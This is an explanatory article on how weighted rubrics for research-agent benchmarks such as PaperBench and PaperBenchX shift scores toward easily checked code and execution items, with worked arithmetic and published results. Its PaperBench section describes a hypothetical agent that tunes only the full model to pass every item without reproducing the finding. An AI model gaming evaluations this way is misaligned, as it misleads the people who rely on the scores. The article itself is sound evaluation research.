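# How detailed grading rubrics for research tasks come to favor items that are easy to check

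## What a grading rubric is and how its weights become a score

A grading rubric is a list or tree of weighted criteria for marking one piece of work. Teachers use rubrics for essays and long exam answers, and developers of large language models have adopted them for tasks where no program can simply mark an answer right or wrong. In their survey of that work, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) name four properties of a rubric: its criteria are explicit, they have a stated structure, they divide into independent units, and graders can evaluate each unit reproducibly.

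Research by AI agents is one of these tasks. An agent may have to rebuild the experiments of a published paper, or search the web and write a long report. A second language model then marks the result against the rubric, one small criterion at a time. Developers use the total to compare agents, and some also use it as the reward in training. A rubric's author can easily write thirty criteria about whether a piece of code exists or an experiment ran, but will struggle to write thirty about whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. How much this skews the final grade depends on how the weights combine.

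### Why research needs a rubric

An arithmetic problem has one right answer, so a program can grade a student's answer by comparing the two. But two competent teams replicating a machine-learning paper will write different code and get numbers that differ a little from the paper's and from each other's, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

Experts can do this, but *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found that grading a single replication attempt can take an expert tens of hours. Experts can also compare two finished pieces of work and say which they prefer, but *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, describes that approach as costly to scale and hard to reproduce. A language model is cheaper, but a single overall grade from a model has its own problems. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that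 a model's direct scores can cluster on one value, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and that a grader who marks several qualities together tends to let the impression of one affect the marks for the rest. Marking each criterion separately reduces that risk and also shows which criteria the graders disagree about.

Small criteria also give partial credit. Starace and colleagues point out that they could have graded replications only on whether the results match the paper's, since that is what replication means. They added criteria about writing and running the code so that an agent's score would rise gradually as it improved. The choice is sensible, and it already makes the rubric favor criteria about code, because the intermediate steps of a computational study are mostly writing and running code.

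### Items that a judge can look up and items that need judgment

An item is a single criterion that receives its own mark. The judge is the language model that decides whether the work meets each item; some papers call it a verifier. Most judges mark each item pass or fail, but some use a finer scale. In *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of research agents, the judge rates each item from 0 to 4 and the scoring program divides the rating by 4.

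Suppose an agent has to replicate a paper that adds a component to a forecasting method, reports better accuracy, and explains why the component helps. A checkable item is one that the judge can settle by looking for a stated thing in the code, logs, output or text. Two examples are "the training script uses the learning rate given in the paper's appendix" and "the evaluation ran on all four datasets and the log contains a score for each". An interpretive item concerns whether a design, inference or conclusion is sound, and the judge has to consider the work as a whole to settle it. "The comparison with the older method is fair" is interpretive because the judge must weigh whether both methods had similar data, tuning and computing time. "The ablation supports the explanation given" is also interpretive. An ablation is an experiment that removes one component and measures how the results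 change. Accuracy may fall only because the remaining model is smaller, in which case the fall lends little support to the paper's explanation.

The difference is one of degree. Starace and colleagues print one item that requires the recorded scores to show a drop in average accuracy in every set-up when a particular term is removed from the method. The judge can read this off a table once it has found the right numbers. The item covers the result of an ablation but not what the ablation proves. An item about code can require more judgment than it seems to, since a reader often cannot tell whether an implementation is correct without running it.

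Disagreement between judges gives a rough measure of the gradation. Rao and Callison-Burch had two language models grade three research systems on 65 questions about AI, with 931 items in all. The models disagreed on 27.9% of the verdicts for items about critical analysis. Even on simple items, those about enumeration and depth, they disagreed on 14 to 15%. These figures are approximate because items were grouped by keyword and could fall into several groups. Human graders disagree too. In *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of web-research reports, two or three experts per report marked 402 items and initially disagreed on 65 of them, about one in six, even though the benchmark's guidelines give priority to objective items and limit unavoidable matters of preference to optional ones.

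Such guidelines follow from the properties in the survey by Chen and colleagues. The learning rate is an ideal item for a rubric writer who wants independent units with reproducible verdicts. An item on whether an ablation supports an explanation is less independent, because the verdict depends on how the agent trained the models, which runs it compared and what else changed between them, and other items also cover these.

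### From marks to a score

In a flat rubric the items form a single list. Let item *i* have weight $w_i$, and let $v_i$ be 1 if the work meets the item and 0 if it does not. The score is the weighted fraction of items met:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If all the weights are equal, the score is the fraction of items met. Some rubrics also list faults, which have negative weights. In the version Rao and Callison-Burch use, each fault lowers the numerator by the size of its weight, the denominator includes only the positive weights, and the score cannot fall below zero. Work that earns 8 of 10 positive points and commits one fault of weight −2 therefore scores 60%.

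Equal weighting is common, and it can distort scores even in tiny rubrics. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the capital of France where a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing outscores the right answer, because the style items outnumber the single item on factual accuracy. In another example, three overlapping items reward the same recommendation three times.

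A tree-shaped rubric, of which PaperBench is the best-known example, groups the items under broader headings. The items are the leaves. The author of the rubric gives every node a weight relative to its siblings, the other nodes under the same parent, and each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. The averages pass upward until the root has a score. An item's effective weight, its share of the total, is the product of the normalized weights on the path down to it:

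$$e_i = \prod_{u \in \mathrm{path}(i)} \frac{w_u}{\sum_{s \in \mathrm{sib}(u)} w_s}, \qquad S = \sum_i e_i v_i$$

Here path(*i*) contains item *i* and every node above it except the root, and sib(*u*) contains *u* and its siblings. In the simplest case, each node divides its weight equally among its children. *RubricsTree* (2026) uses this method for health assistants.

The effective weights add up to 1, so any tree can be replaced by a flat rubric that gives exactly the same scores. A tree does change how people choose the weights, because its author only has to compare each node with its siblings, and never a learning rate directly with the soundness of a conclusion.

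### A rubric with twenty items

In a small example tree for the replication described above, the root has three branches: Methods, with weight 2 and ten equal items; Experiments, with weight 1 and eight equal items; and Findings, with weight 1 and two equal items, "the numbers match" and "the ablation supports the explanation given". Only the ablation item is assumed to be interpretive here.

| Branch | Items | Share of the item count | Share of the total weight | Effective weight of each item |
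|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 10 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Experiments | 8 | 40% | 25% | 3.125% |
| Findings | 2 | 10% | 25% | 12.5% |

The count share of a kind of item is the fraction of all items that are of that kind, and its weight share is the fraction of the total score that those items carry. The ablation item has a count share of 1 in 20, or 5%, and a weight share of 1/4 × 1/2, or 12.5%. Work that fails only this item scores 87.5% in the tree, but would score 95% in a flat list of twenty equally weighted items.

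Suppose the author now replaces one Methods item, "the training procedure follows the paper", with five narrower ones about the optimizer, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps and the random seeds. The agent's task stays the same. The flat rubric with equal weights now has 24 items, so the ablation item's share drops from 1 in 20 to 1 in 24, about 4.2%. If the author splits all ten Methods items this way, the share drops to 1 in 60. In the tree, the share stays at 12.5% in both cases because Methods is still worth half the score.

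Counting items therefore does not reveal an imbalance of weight, and splitting items more finely can create one. The tree only partly prevents this. When the five new items sit directly under Methods with equal weights, the training procedure accounts for 17.9% of the total instead of 5%, and the other nine Methods items lose weight. The ablation item can lose weight in the same way when another item in its branch is split. If the author replaces "the numbers match" with seven items, one for each table in the paper, Findings has eight items and the ablation item's share of the total weight falls to 3.125%, which is less than its share of the item count, 1 in 26.

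The two shares diverge in the rubric published in *ResearchFlow-Eval*, where a heading with three items and a heading with ten items each carry 25% of the stage they belong to. One item is therefore worth about 8.3% of the stage under the shorter heading and 2.5% under the longer one. *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark of financial search with 701 items, reports both the unweighted pass rate and the weighted score.

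### Weights that people set by hand

When all items have equal weights, splitting one into several raises its share of the score by arithmetic alone. Choosing each weight with care may not cancel this effect, judging by experiments in decision analysis, where people assign weights to the objectives of a plan before comparing options. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviews five experiments in which people weighted all objectives in one flat list. In all five, dividing an objective raised the combined weight of its parts, which the field calls the splitting bias. The bias has appeared even among participants told to avoid it. Most participants in this literature were students making hypothetical decisions.

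Grouping objectives in a tree distorts their weights in a different way, because people avoid giving a main branch a very high or very low weight. Objectives in a small branch therefore each end up with more weight than those in a large one. Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 real decisions about the environment and energy and concluded that hierarchical weighting seems sensitive to this effect. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that people start from equal shares within each group and then adjust too little. Employees of an electric utility weighted the same objectives with and without a hierarchy, and their weights were consistent with this explanation.

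The same doubt applies to the 12.5% in the twenty-item tree. Someone may have judged the ablation two and a half times as important as any Methods item, or the weight may result from its branch having only two items. A reader can't tell which from the number alone. Neither share shows whether the total measures good research, which educational testers call the question of validity.

A rubric's author can at least prevent the number of items on a subject from determining that subject's total weight. Poeltl and colleagues grade spreadsheets on 129 criteria in 12 categories. Between 105 and 126 of the criteria apply to any one task, but they keep each category's weight the same across tasks. Adding a formatting criterion therefore reduces the weight of the other formatting criteria without changing the weight of calculation accuracy.

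### When the weights change the result

Reweighting often moves results only a little. Yang and colleagues had a language model compare items two at a time for importance and derived weights from its answers. Across six benchmarks, scores with these weights picked the better of two responses more often than equally weighted scores did, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the items and verdicts fixed and changed only how the marks were combined. Flat scoring with an importance rating for each item picked the preferred response 73.2% of the time under one judge and 73.0% under another, compared with 72.6% and 71.3% for tree scoring. The study used health and general-purpose questions and included no research replications.

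A little algebra suggests why the effect was small there and could be larger in research. Let *a* be the weight share of the interpretive items, and let $P_c$ and $P_n$ be the weighted pass rates on checkable and interpretive items. Then

$$S = (1-a)\,P_c + a\,P_n$$

and raising *a* by some amount changes the score by that amount times $P_n - P_c$. If the better response is better on both kinds of item, no choice of *a* alters the ranking. Suppose instead that, over many tasks, one agent passes 90% of the checkable items and 30% of the interpretive ones, while another passes 80% of each. At a weight share of 5% the first agent leads by 87% to 80%. At 12.5%, the share in the twenty-item tree, it still leads, by 82.5% to 80%. The second agent overtakes it only once interpretive items carry more than a sixth of the total.

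## PaperBench: 8,316 pass-or-fail items for replicating papers

PaperBench is useful for studying interpretive items in real rubrics because its designers published detailed counts and scores for each type of item. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released the benchmark in April 2025 to measure how well AI agents can replicate machine-learning research. It covers 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Each paper has a tree-shaped rubric, and together the rubrics contain 8,316 items, each of which a judge marks pass or fail.

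The agent receives the paper and an addendum with clarifications from its authors. It has to write all the code from scratch, without consulting the authors' code or seeing the rubric, and submit a repository with a script that runs every experiment. The evaluators then copy the repository to a clean machine with one graphics processor and run the script, so that they can tell results the code produces from result files the agent left behind. In the 2025 experiments, each script could run for up to 12 hours, but the average was 5.5 minutes, which suggests that few of them ran the full experiments.

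The choice of papers already favored engineering. Starace and colleagues required each paper to have at least one substantial experiment that takes real engineering work to replicate, and they excluded theory papers, position papers and studies that need new data from people. They contacted 42 papers' authors, and 20 agreed to help. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors then checked and corrected it. A rubric took several weeks from first reading to final approval.

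### Three types of item

Every item belongs to one of three types. The type determines the question that the judge answers and the files that it sees.

| Item type | Question for the judge | Files from the submission that the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Code Development | Does the source code contain a correct implementation of this? | Documentation, source code, script |
| Execution | Did this step run successfully when the script ran? | Documentation, source code, script, log |
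| Result Match | Does the outcome agree with the paper's results? | Documentation, script, log, output files |

One Code Development item, from the rubric for a reinforcement-learning paper, requires an encoder network to rescale the reward to the range from 0 to 1 and sort it into 32 bins. A typical Execution item requires the evaluation code to have run on every configuration in one of the paper's tables and recorded the scores. Result Match items concern the resulting numbers and leave some room for judgment, since the instructions to agents allow a reasonable margin of error and require only that results follow the paper's general trends.

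No item type covers interpretation. Starace and colleagues label the third type "Results Analysis" in one table, but the judge still checks whether the outcomes agree with the paper's. The task partly explains this gap, since an agent in PaperBench writes no discussion and draws no conclusions of its own. The only prose it must submit is a file describing what it achieved and how the code is organized.

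The table also shows that the judge is never given the source code and the output files together. It gets the code and the log for an Execution item, and the log and the outputs for a Result Match item. It can therefore miss a fault in the code that matters only because of its effect on the results.

### The 15-minute rule

PaperBench's rubric writers keep dividing a requirement until they estimate that an expert who knows the paper could check it in less than 15 minutes. Starace and colleagues give two reasons for such small items: they allow partial credit and are easier for the judge to mark.

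In practice, the items are even smaller. A rubric has 416 items on average, so even an expert who spent 40 hours grading one submission would average less than six minutes per item.

The rule allows interpretive items, and an expert can settle some of them quickly, but it makes them harder to keep. To decide whether an ablation supports a paper's explanation, an expert may have to read the code, find out how the agent tuned each version and compare several sets of results. If that takes two hours, the rubric's author has to split the item. The obvious way is to write an item for each fact the expert would check, such as whether the code for the ablation exists, whether the runs finished and whether the accuracy fell. No item then covers the expert's final step, which is to judge whether those facts together support the explanation.

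### From the parts to the whole

The second rule is meant to fill that gap. If a submission meets all of a node's children, PaperBench assumes it meets the parent too. The judge therefore marks only the leaves.

The rule fails in simple cases. Suppose the forecasting paper from the earlier example has a node for the finding that the new component improves accuracy, with four children:

- the code implements the method with the component (Code Development);
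- the code implements the method without the component (Code Development);
- the script evaluated both versions on all four datasets and recorded the scores (Execution);
- the recorded scores show lower average accuracy without the component (Result Match).

An agent could try forty settings for the full version, keep the one that does best on the test data, and run the reduced version once with default settings. All four of the node's children would pass, so the node would score 100%. But the agent would not have reproduced the finding, because trying more settings for the full version could produce the gap in accuracy even if the component did nothing.

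The judge is unlikely to catch this. It marks the Result Match item using the scores, without seeing the source code that contains the search. It does have the code when it marks the Code Development items, but not the scores. Its prompt also limits what it checks: it is told to be strict, but also "do not check for things that are outside of your scope".

A fifth child requiring equal tuning would fill this gap in the rubric, but the rubric's writer has to foresee each fault. That is easier for replication than for other research, because the paper describes its own procedure and the writer can go through it step by step. Many departures from the procedure will therefore fail some item. But training on test data would need a sixth item, and a lucky choice of random seeds a seventh. All of these can be checked, so the rubric would grow longer without ever including an item on whether the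 comparison is fair.

The rule also applies only when every child passes. Otherwise, a parent's score is a weighted average, which can be high even when the finding failed to replicate. Suppose another agent tunes both versions equally and finds that accuracy rises when it removes the component. The first three children pass and the fourth fails, so with equal weights the node scores 75%, although the agent's data contradict the finding.

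Starace and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in the rubrics, which list results after the methods that produce them but don't specify the exact dependencies between items. They suggest that future rubrics record these dependencies in a graph. A scoring program could then withhold credit for a result when the code behind it is wrong. The graph would not help with the forty settings, because no item fails there.

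### How many items of each type

Starace and colleagues publish the number of items of each type for each paper but no totals by type, so the totals below are sums of those counts. The last two columns show how much a few long rubrics affect the totals.

| Item type | Items | Share of all items | Average of the 20 papers' shares | Share of all items without the "pinn" rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
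| Code Development | 3,674 | 44.2% | 53% | 55.8% |
| Execution | 4,076 | 49.0% | 33% | 35.6% |
| Result Match | 566 | 6.8% | 14% | 8.6% |

The "pinn" rubric belongs to a paper on physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to satisfy a differential equation. It has 1,963 items, nearly a quarter of the benchmark's total. Of these, 1,815 are Execution items, which make up 92.5% of the rubric and 44.5% of all Execution items in PaperBench. Without this rubric, Code Development is the largest type by a wide margin.

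The pooled figures therefore give a poor picture of a typical rubric. They also weight papers differently from PaperBench's main score, which is the plain average over the 20 papers. The "pinn" paper counts for a twentieth of that score, the same as a paper on generative models whose rubric has only 69 items. Averaging the papers' shares is fairer, and it puts Result Match at about one item in seven instead of one in fifteen. The shares range from 1.1% in "pinn" to 41% in a rubric on adapting image generators to small datasets.

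The long rubrics are long because of their items on code and execution. Result Match items make up 126 of the 5,408 items (2.3%) in the five longest rubrics and 440 of the 2,908 items (15.1%) in the other fifteen. The "pinn" rubric has 22 Result Match items, close to the median of 21 for all 20 papers. An author can add items by splitting the work into more settings, training runs or pieces of code, but the number of results that the paper reports stays the same.

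### The case for so many items about code

The designers have a good reason for this arrangement, which is that it gives agents partial credit. Only the 566 Result Match items measure replication itself, and the rubrics contain nearly fourteen other items for each of them. Starace and colleagues expected matching results to be very hard for agents. A rubric with only Result Match items would have given nearly every agent in 2025 a score of about zero, so it could not have shown whether one model was closer to replicating a paper than another.

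PaperBench also considers the opposite design, a rubric with only Code Development items. In principle it would be enough, because correct code would run and give the right results. The paper rejects this design because nobody can fully establish that code is correct without running it, so Execution and Result Match items serve as a check on the verdicts about code.

The argument justifies having items on code and execution, but it doesn't settle how much of the score they should carry. Rubric authors could keep all 7,750 of these items and put them in branches with low weights. The items would then still separate weak agents from one another, while most of the score would depend on results. The designers wanted the weights to reflect a requirement's importance, not how hard it is to implement, so the weights could have offset the large number of code and execution items.

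### What the weights seem to be

The counts alone cannot show whether they did, because the 1,815 Execution items in the "pinn" rubric share whatever weight their parent nodes have. An exact answer would require multiplying out the weights in the public rubric files. Starace and colleagues do not report this calculation, but their published scores allow a rough estimate.

Let $a_D$, $a_E$ and $a_R$ be the weight shares of Code Development, Execution and Result Match, and let $P_D$, $P_E$ and $P_R$ be an agent's scores on each type. For a single rubric,

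$$S = a_D P_D + a_E P_E + a_R P_R .$$

No term can be negative, so $a_D$ is at most $S / P_D$. The agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% overall and 35.4% on Code Development, so $a_D$ is at most 21.0/35.4, or about 0.59.

Code's true share is probably not far below the ceiling. The same agent scored only 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match, so those two types together added less than one point to its total of 21.0. The other 20-plus points came from code, so on these figures code's share would have to be at least 0.57.

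However, the scores support only a rough estimate that the share is somewhat over half. The equation holds within one rubric, but the published scores are averages over 20 rubrics in which code has different shares. The same ratio for the other agents ranges from 0.51 to 0.68. Claude's results for the individual papers average 19.8%, not 21.0%, which would lower the ceiling to 0.56.

On average, code items make up 53% of the count, so the hand-set weights do not seem to have moved much of the score from code to the other two types. The split of the remaining weight between Execution and Result Match is unknown, because agents scored too close to zero on both for anyone to work it out from their totals.

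A submission without a working script fails every Execution and Result Match item. But if the judge accepted all of its code as correct, the submission would still score above 50%, about twice the score of the best agent in the 2025 experiments.

### Scores by type in 2025

The 2025 scores are out of date, but they are the only ones that Starace and colleagues break down by type, and they include a human baseline. BasicAgent is a simple program that lets a model use tools and end its run at any point. IterativeAgent makes the model keep working until its time runs out.

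| Submission | Overall | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

With BasicAgent, OpenAI's o1 scored three times as high as Claude on Execution but finished almost eight points behind overall, because Claude wrote more code that the judge accepted. The weights did not determine which agent came first, though. If Result Match had carried no weight, Execution would have needed about four-fifths of the total for o1 to tie with Claude.

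The weights had a much larger effect on the size of the scores. If each type had counted for a third, Claude's 21.0% would have been 12.6%. Claude matched less than 1% of the results by weight, so reading either score as the share of the research it replicated would be badly wrong.

The human figures come from eight people who held or were working toward doctorates in machine learning. Three of them attempted each paper, and the best attempt counted. They worked part-time for up to four weeks, and the scores in the table are for 48 hours of work on three papers. o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. In an extended run, o1 led the humans at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

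Even these experts matched few results. Their scores also suggest that the weights differ between papers. If the overall score and the scores by type describe the same submissions, code carries 40% to 51% of the weight on those three papers, depending on how the rest of the weight is divided. That is less than the estimate for the full set.

### A cheaper version that grades only code

Starace and colleagues estimated that running the full benchmark cost $400 per paper for a 12-hour run with o1, plus $66 for the judge. To reduce the cost, they released a second version, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which nobody runs the script and the judge marks only the Code Development items. Grading then costs about $10 per paper.

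PaperBench describes scores on its code-only version as a noisy early indication of scores on the full version. For o1, the two scores had a correlation of 0.48, so the code-only score accounts for only 23% of the variation in the full score. This is low, given that code carries over half the weight in the full version and o1 earned almost all of its points from code. The correlation could be low because o1's results varied a good deal from run to run, and because code has more weight in some rubrics than in others, so the same code score adds more to some totals.

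### Which items the judge marks most accurately

Starace and colleagues found that the judge did best on results and worst on code, the opposite of what one might expect if rubric authors prefer items that are easy to check. They graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the judge's verdicts with their own using the F1 score, which falls when the judge passes items that should fail or fails items that should pass. A perfect judge scores 1, and random marking scored just under 0.5.

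The judge in the main experiments, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.94 on Result Match, 0.82 on Execution and 0.72 on Code Development. The stronger and far more expensive o1 scored 0.88, 0.84 and 0.74. All five models in the comparison scored highest on Result Match.

The order makes sense given what the judge has to do. For a Result Match item, it often only has to find a number in an output file and compare it with the paper. For a Code Development item, it has to read an implementation and decide whether it is correct, which the designers consider infeasible to do fully. In a large repository, it also sees at most the ten files it ranked most relevant. Part of the advantage on results may come from the test set, since partial replications lack many results and a missing file is easy to mark as a fail.

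So an item can name a specific thing in the code and still be hard to mark. The judge is least accurate on the type of item that carries the most weight in PaperBench. Random errors on hundreds of items would largely cancel out in the total, but a tendency to accept code that merely looks right would inflate it.

The result also weakens one explanation for the small number of Result Match items, which is that the designers avoided them because the judge couldn't grade them reliably. But the judge grades these items by comparing numbers, and its score of 0.94 doesn't show that it could assess whether those numbers support a conclusion.

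### Grading whole branches at once

Starace and colleagues also tried a coarser rubric. They cut the tree at a chosen depth and merged everything under each node at that depth into one item containing the text of all its parts. The judge gave each merged item a single score between 0 and 1. On one submission, cutting the tree at its third level gave nearly the same total as the full rubric and reduced the cost of grading to a tenth.

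PaperBench calls the result preliminary and reports that the method worked badly in other cases, but predicts that rubrics will need less splitting as judges improve. That would relax the 15-minute rule and leave room for larger questions. The experiment did not test such questions, because the merged items contained the same requirements as before. A judge that reads all four children of the forecasting node together is more likely to notice the forty settings, but only if it sees both the code and the outputs and its instructions let it lower the score for a fault that no item mentions.

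### PaperBench in 2026

OpenAI has used PaperBench to track a risk as well as to compare models. In the December 2025 system card for its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI reported the highest score yet by one of its models on a subset of ten papers. PaperBench was one of four tests behind its conclusion that the model could not yet match a capable mid-career research engineer. Generous credit for code is fairly harmless in that setting, because a score that overstates an agent's ability makes it harder to declare a model safe.

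In work that aims to show progress, the same error makes the agent look better than it is, and several of these projects have used Code-Dev, the version of PaperBench that grades only code. *KLong* (2026), which trains agents for very long tasks, tests on several benchmarks, including Code-Dev. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a small subset of Code-Dev, citing the expense and slowness of the full evaluation.

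The two versions are easy to confuse. *DeepCode* (2025) concludes that its coding system exceeds experts at the task because it averaged 75.9% on the three papers with a human baseline, against 72.4% for the best human attempts. The 72.4% covers only Code Development items. The same people scored 41.4% overall and 8.9% on results, and they had spent part of their time running experiments. The comparison is only about writing code that the judge accepts, and even there the lead of 3.5 points is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 4.5.

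*ReproAgent* (2026) contains a similar mismatch. Its system scores 73.7% on Code-Dev, and a table compares this with averages of 19.8% and 16.2% for the two agents from the original PaperBench experiments. Those are Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averages on the full benchmark, where the agents could also lose points for failing to run experiments or match results. On code alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4% and 27.5% with those agents. The gain over the better baseline is still large, but it is about 38 points rather than the 54 in the table, and some of it comes from a newer model.

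Recent scores on the full rubrics are scarcer. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a study of how well agents keep to a requested working time, included three PaperBench papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 40.1% on them, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 35.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 31.8%. The requested times ranged from 5 minutes to 3.3 hours, far less than the 48 hours that the human experts had.

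These averages come from four, seven and nine runs respectively, too few to rank the models. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko kept the original rubrics but replaced the judge with GPT-6 Luna. The old and new judges both marked two submissions and agreed on 97% of the items, but one submission's total changed by 5.6 points. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also stopped each script after four hours, a limit that 6 of the 19 reproductions reached.

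Agents now reach in a few hours or less a total score that took experts two full days in 2025, though possibly on different papers. The study doesn't break the scores down by type of item, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is in results. If code carries over half the weight, as it seems to on the full set, an agent can score 40% without matching any results. Newer replication benchmarks such as *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) report separate scores for the stages of the work.

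## PaperBenchX and RECLAIM: partial credit compared with support for the paper's claim

PaperBench's designers divided each whole paper into hundreds of requirements. Two benchmarks from 2026 start instead from a single claim in each paper. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives each attempt one overall verdict. PaperBenchX, from UniPat AI, keeps a weighted rubric but builds it from the evidence the claim needs. Its design is closer to PaperBench's, so it shows more directly what changes when a rubric starts from a claim.

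### A rubric built around one claim

PaperBenchX has 93 tasks, each from a different paper, in 12 research areas that include antennas, photonics, chemistry, biology and robotics. For each task, an expert picks one claim that an agent can test with the available software and computing time, and decides which measurements would support it. The agent receives the paper, the simulation software and a description of the experiment, but not the rubric or the expert's solution. Time limits run from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7.

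The PaperBenchX rubrics contain 3,168 items in total. The median task has 38 items, while PaperBench averages 416 per paper, partly because a PaperBenchX task covers one key experiment rather than a whole paper.

As in PaperBench, the evaluators rerun the agent's script in a clean environment and grade only the files that this rerun produces. Programs check units, file formats and numerical tolerances. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judges the items that need knowledge of the field, and it can consult the expert's reference results. Each item receives a score between 0 and 1.

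Every item belongs to one of three stages. The examples below come from a task about a grating made from a stack of thin layers with slots cut through it. The grating responds sharply to light at certain wavelengths.

| Stage | What the items cover | Example from the grating task | Average score of ten agents | Score of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modeling | The simulated system, its inputs and settings | The simulated grating has the six specified layers | 62.7% | 72.7% |
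| Execution | Simulator runs, logs and output files | The rerun produces new simulator logs and raw data | 61.8% | 69.4% |
| Validation | Analysis of the outputs and numerical support for the claim | The fitted resonances meet the stated conditions | 42.9% | 52.8% |

### Partial scores and full reproduction

GPT-6 Astra did best, with a mean score of 59.08%. It fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%), where full reproduction means a score above 90%. Across the ten agents, the average score was 49.26% and the average full reproduction rate was 8.60%. No agent achieved full reproduction on 71 of the 93 tasks.

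The gap between the two figures doesn't prove that the rubrics are too generous. An agent that earned 59% on every task would have a full-reproduction rate of zero, and 59% might still be a fair measure of its progress.

The stage scores are better evidence. In 304 of the 930 attempts, the agent earned at least 80% on both Modeling and Execution. Those 304 attempts averaged 58.4% on Validation, and only 53 of them passed the 90% threshold. Agents that had built most of the simulation correctly and got it to run still tended to fall well short on the evidence for the paper's claim.

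### What the stages seem to weigh

PaperBenchX gives no weights for the stages, but its averages allow a rough estimate. Modeling and Execution have almost the same average score, so both can be set to $P$ = 62.3%. With $S$ for the total score, $P_V$ for the Validation score and $a_V$ for Validation's weight share,

$$a_V = \frac{P - S}{P - P_V} = \frac{62.3 - 49.3}{62.3 - 42.9} \approx 0.67 .$$

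Validation therefore seems to account for about two-thirds of the weight. The same calculation for individual agents gives values from 0.59 to 0.76, because the averages combine tasks with different weights.

Even the low end of that range is a large change from PaperBench, where code seems to account for more than half the weight. In PaperBenchX, an agent that got full marks on Modeling and Execution but failed every Validation item would score about 33%. At these weights, roughly 24 of GPT-6 Astra's 59 points came from the first two stages.

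### High scores without the central result

Moving weight to Validation doesn't ensure that the score depends on the paper's claim, because Validation also covers secondary measurements. Suppose a task has ten equally weighted Validation items and only one concerns the central result. If Validation carries two-thirds of the total weight, each item is worth 6.7% of the score. An agent that fails the central item and two others, but passes everything else, scores 80%.

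Two of PaperBenchX's case studies follow this pattern. One task concerns a "polarization-insensitive" coupler, which carries light between an optical fiber and a chip and is supposed to work equally well for both polarizations. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 72.9% on this task, even though the difference in loss between the polarizations exceeded the allowed limit.

The other task is about an eight-antenna array for a smartphone. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.5% and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 41.3%. Both ran the simulations and matched several secondary measurements, including some of the isolation between antennas. But neither reproduced the central result, how little power the antennas reflect at their working frequency.

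### What the 90% threshold fixes

The threshold does prevent an agent from reaching full reproduction on modeling and execution alone. Validation carries two-thirds of the weight, so an agent with full marks on the other two stages still needs more than 85% of the Validation weight to pass.

But the threshold applies to the total, regardless of which items the agent fails. In the ten-item example, an agent that fails only the central result scores 93.3%, which counts as full reproduction. The rubric's author can prevent this by giving the central item at least 10% of the total weight. That item then works as a gate, because failing it caps the score at 90% or less, and a score must exceed 90% to qualify. In a rubric of 38 items, the average item carries only 2.6% of the weight, so the central item would need about four times the average.

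A faulty simulation can pass too. Agents met the threshold for reproducing the claim in 80 attempts, but in 27 of those they scored below 80% on Modeling, Execution or both. They may have lost some of that credit for missing records. But Modeling items also cover whether the agent simulated the right physical system, and if it didn't, matching numbers are weak support for the claim.

### Support for a claim as a set of numbers

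PaperBenchX starts from claims, but most of its Validation items still seem checkable. It defines Validation as post-processing and quantitative support for the claim. In the grating task, the judge mostly compares numbers with limits, checking the energy balance, the fitted resonances, the agreement between separate calculations, and whether the results hold steady as the simulation becomes finer.

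The expert makes the interpretive judgments earlier, when deciding which measurements would support the claim. This suits replication, because the claim is known before the agent starts. In original research, the agent makes the claim itself, so nobody can set the tolerances in advance.

The approach also depends on the expert foreseeing how an attempt might go wrong. As a precaution, the designers grade successful, partly successful and invalid workflows before accepting a task, to confirm that a plausible but scientifically wrong one loses credit. Two other experts then review the task. Each task took about ten hours of expert work to construct.

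### How RECLAIM turns a claim into a target

RECLAIM covers 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. A language model summarized the central claim of each of 1,000 sampled papers in one sentence and selected the reported experiment that would test the claim with the fewest resources. It then recorded a target for that experiment, consisting of the settings, the metric, the value in the paper, and the data to which the value applies. Salunkhe and colleagues checked 200 of the papers by hand for available code, data and trained models, and selected the final 100 from these. They also reviewed every extracted field before finalizing the dataset.

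For 62 papers, the agent has to come within 5% of a particular number, or within the paper's own tolerance if it gives one. For 21 it has to beat a baseline, and for 14 it has to clear a threshold. The rest include one target for the size of an improvement and one for a range.

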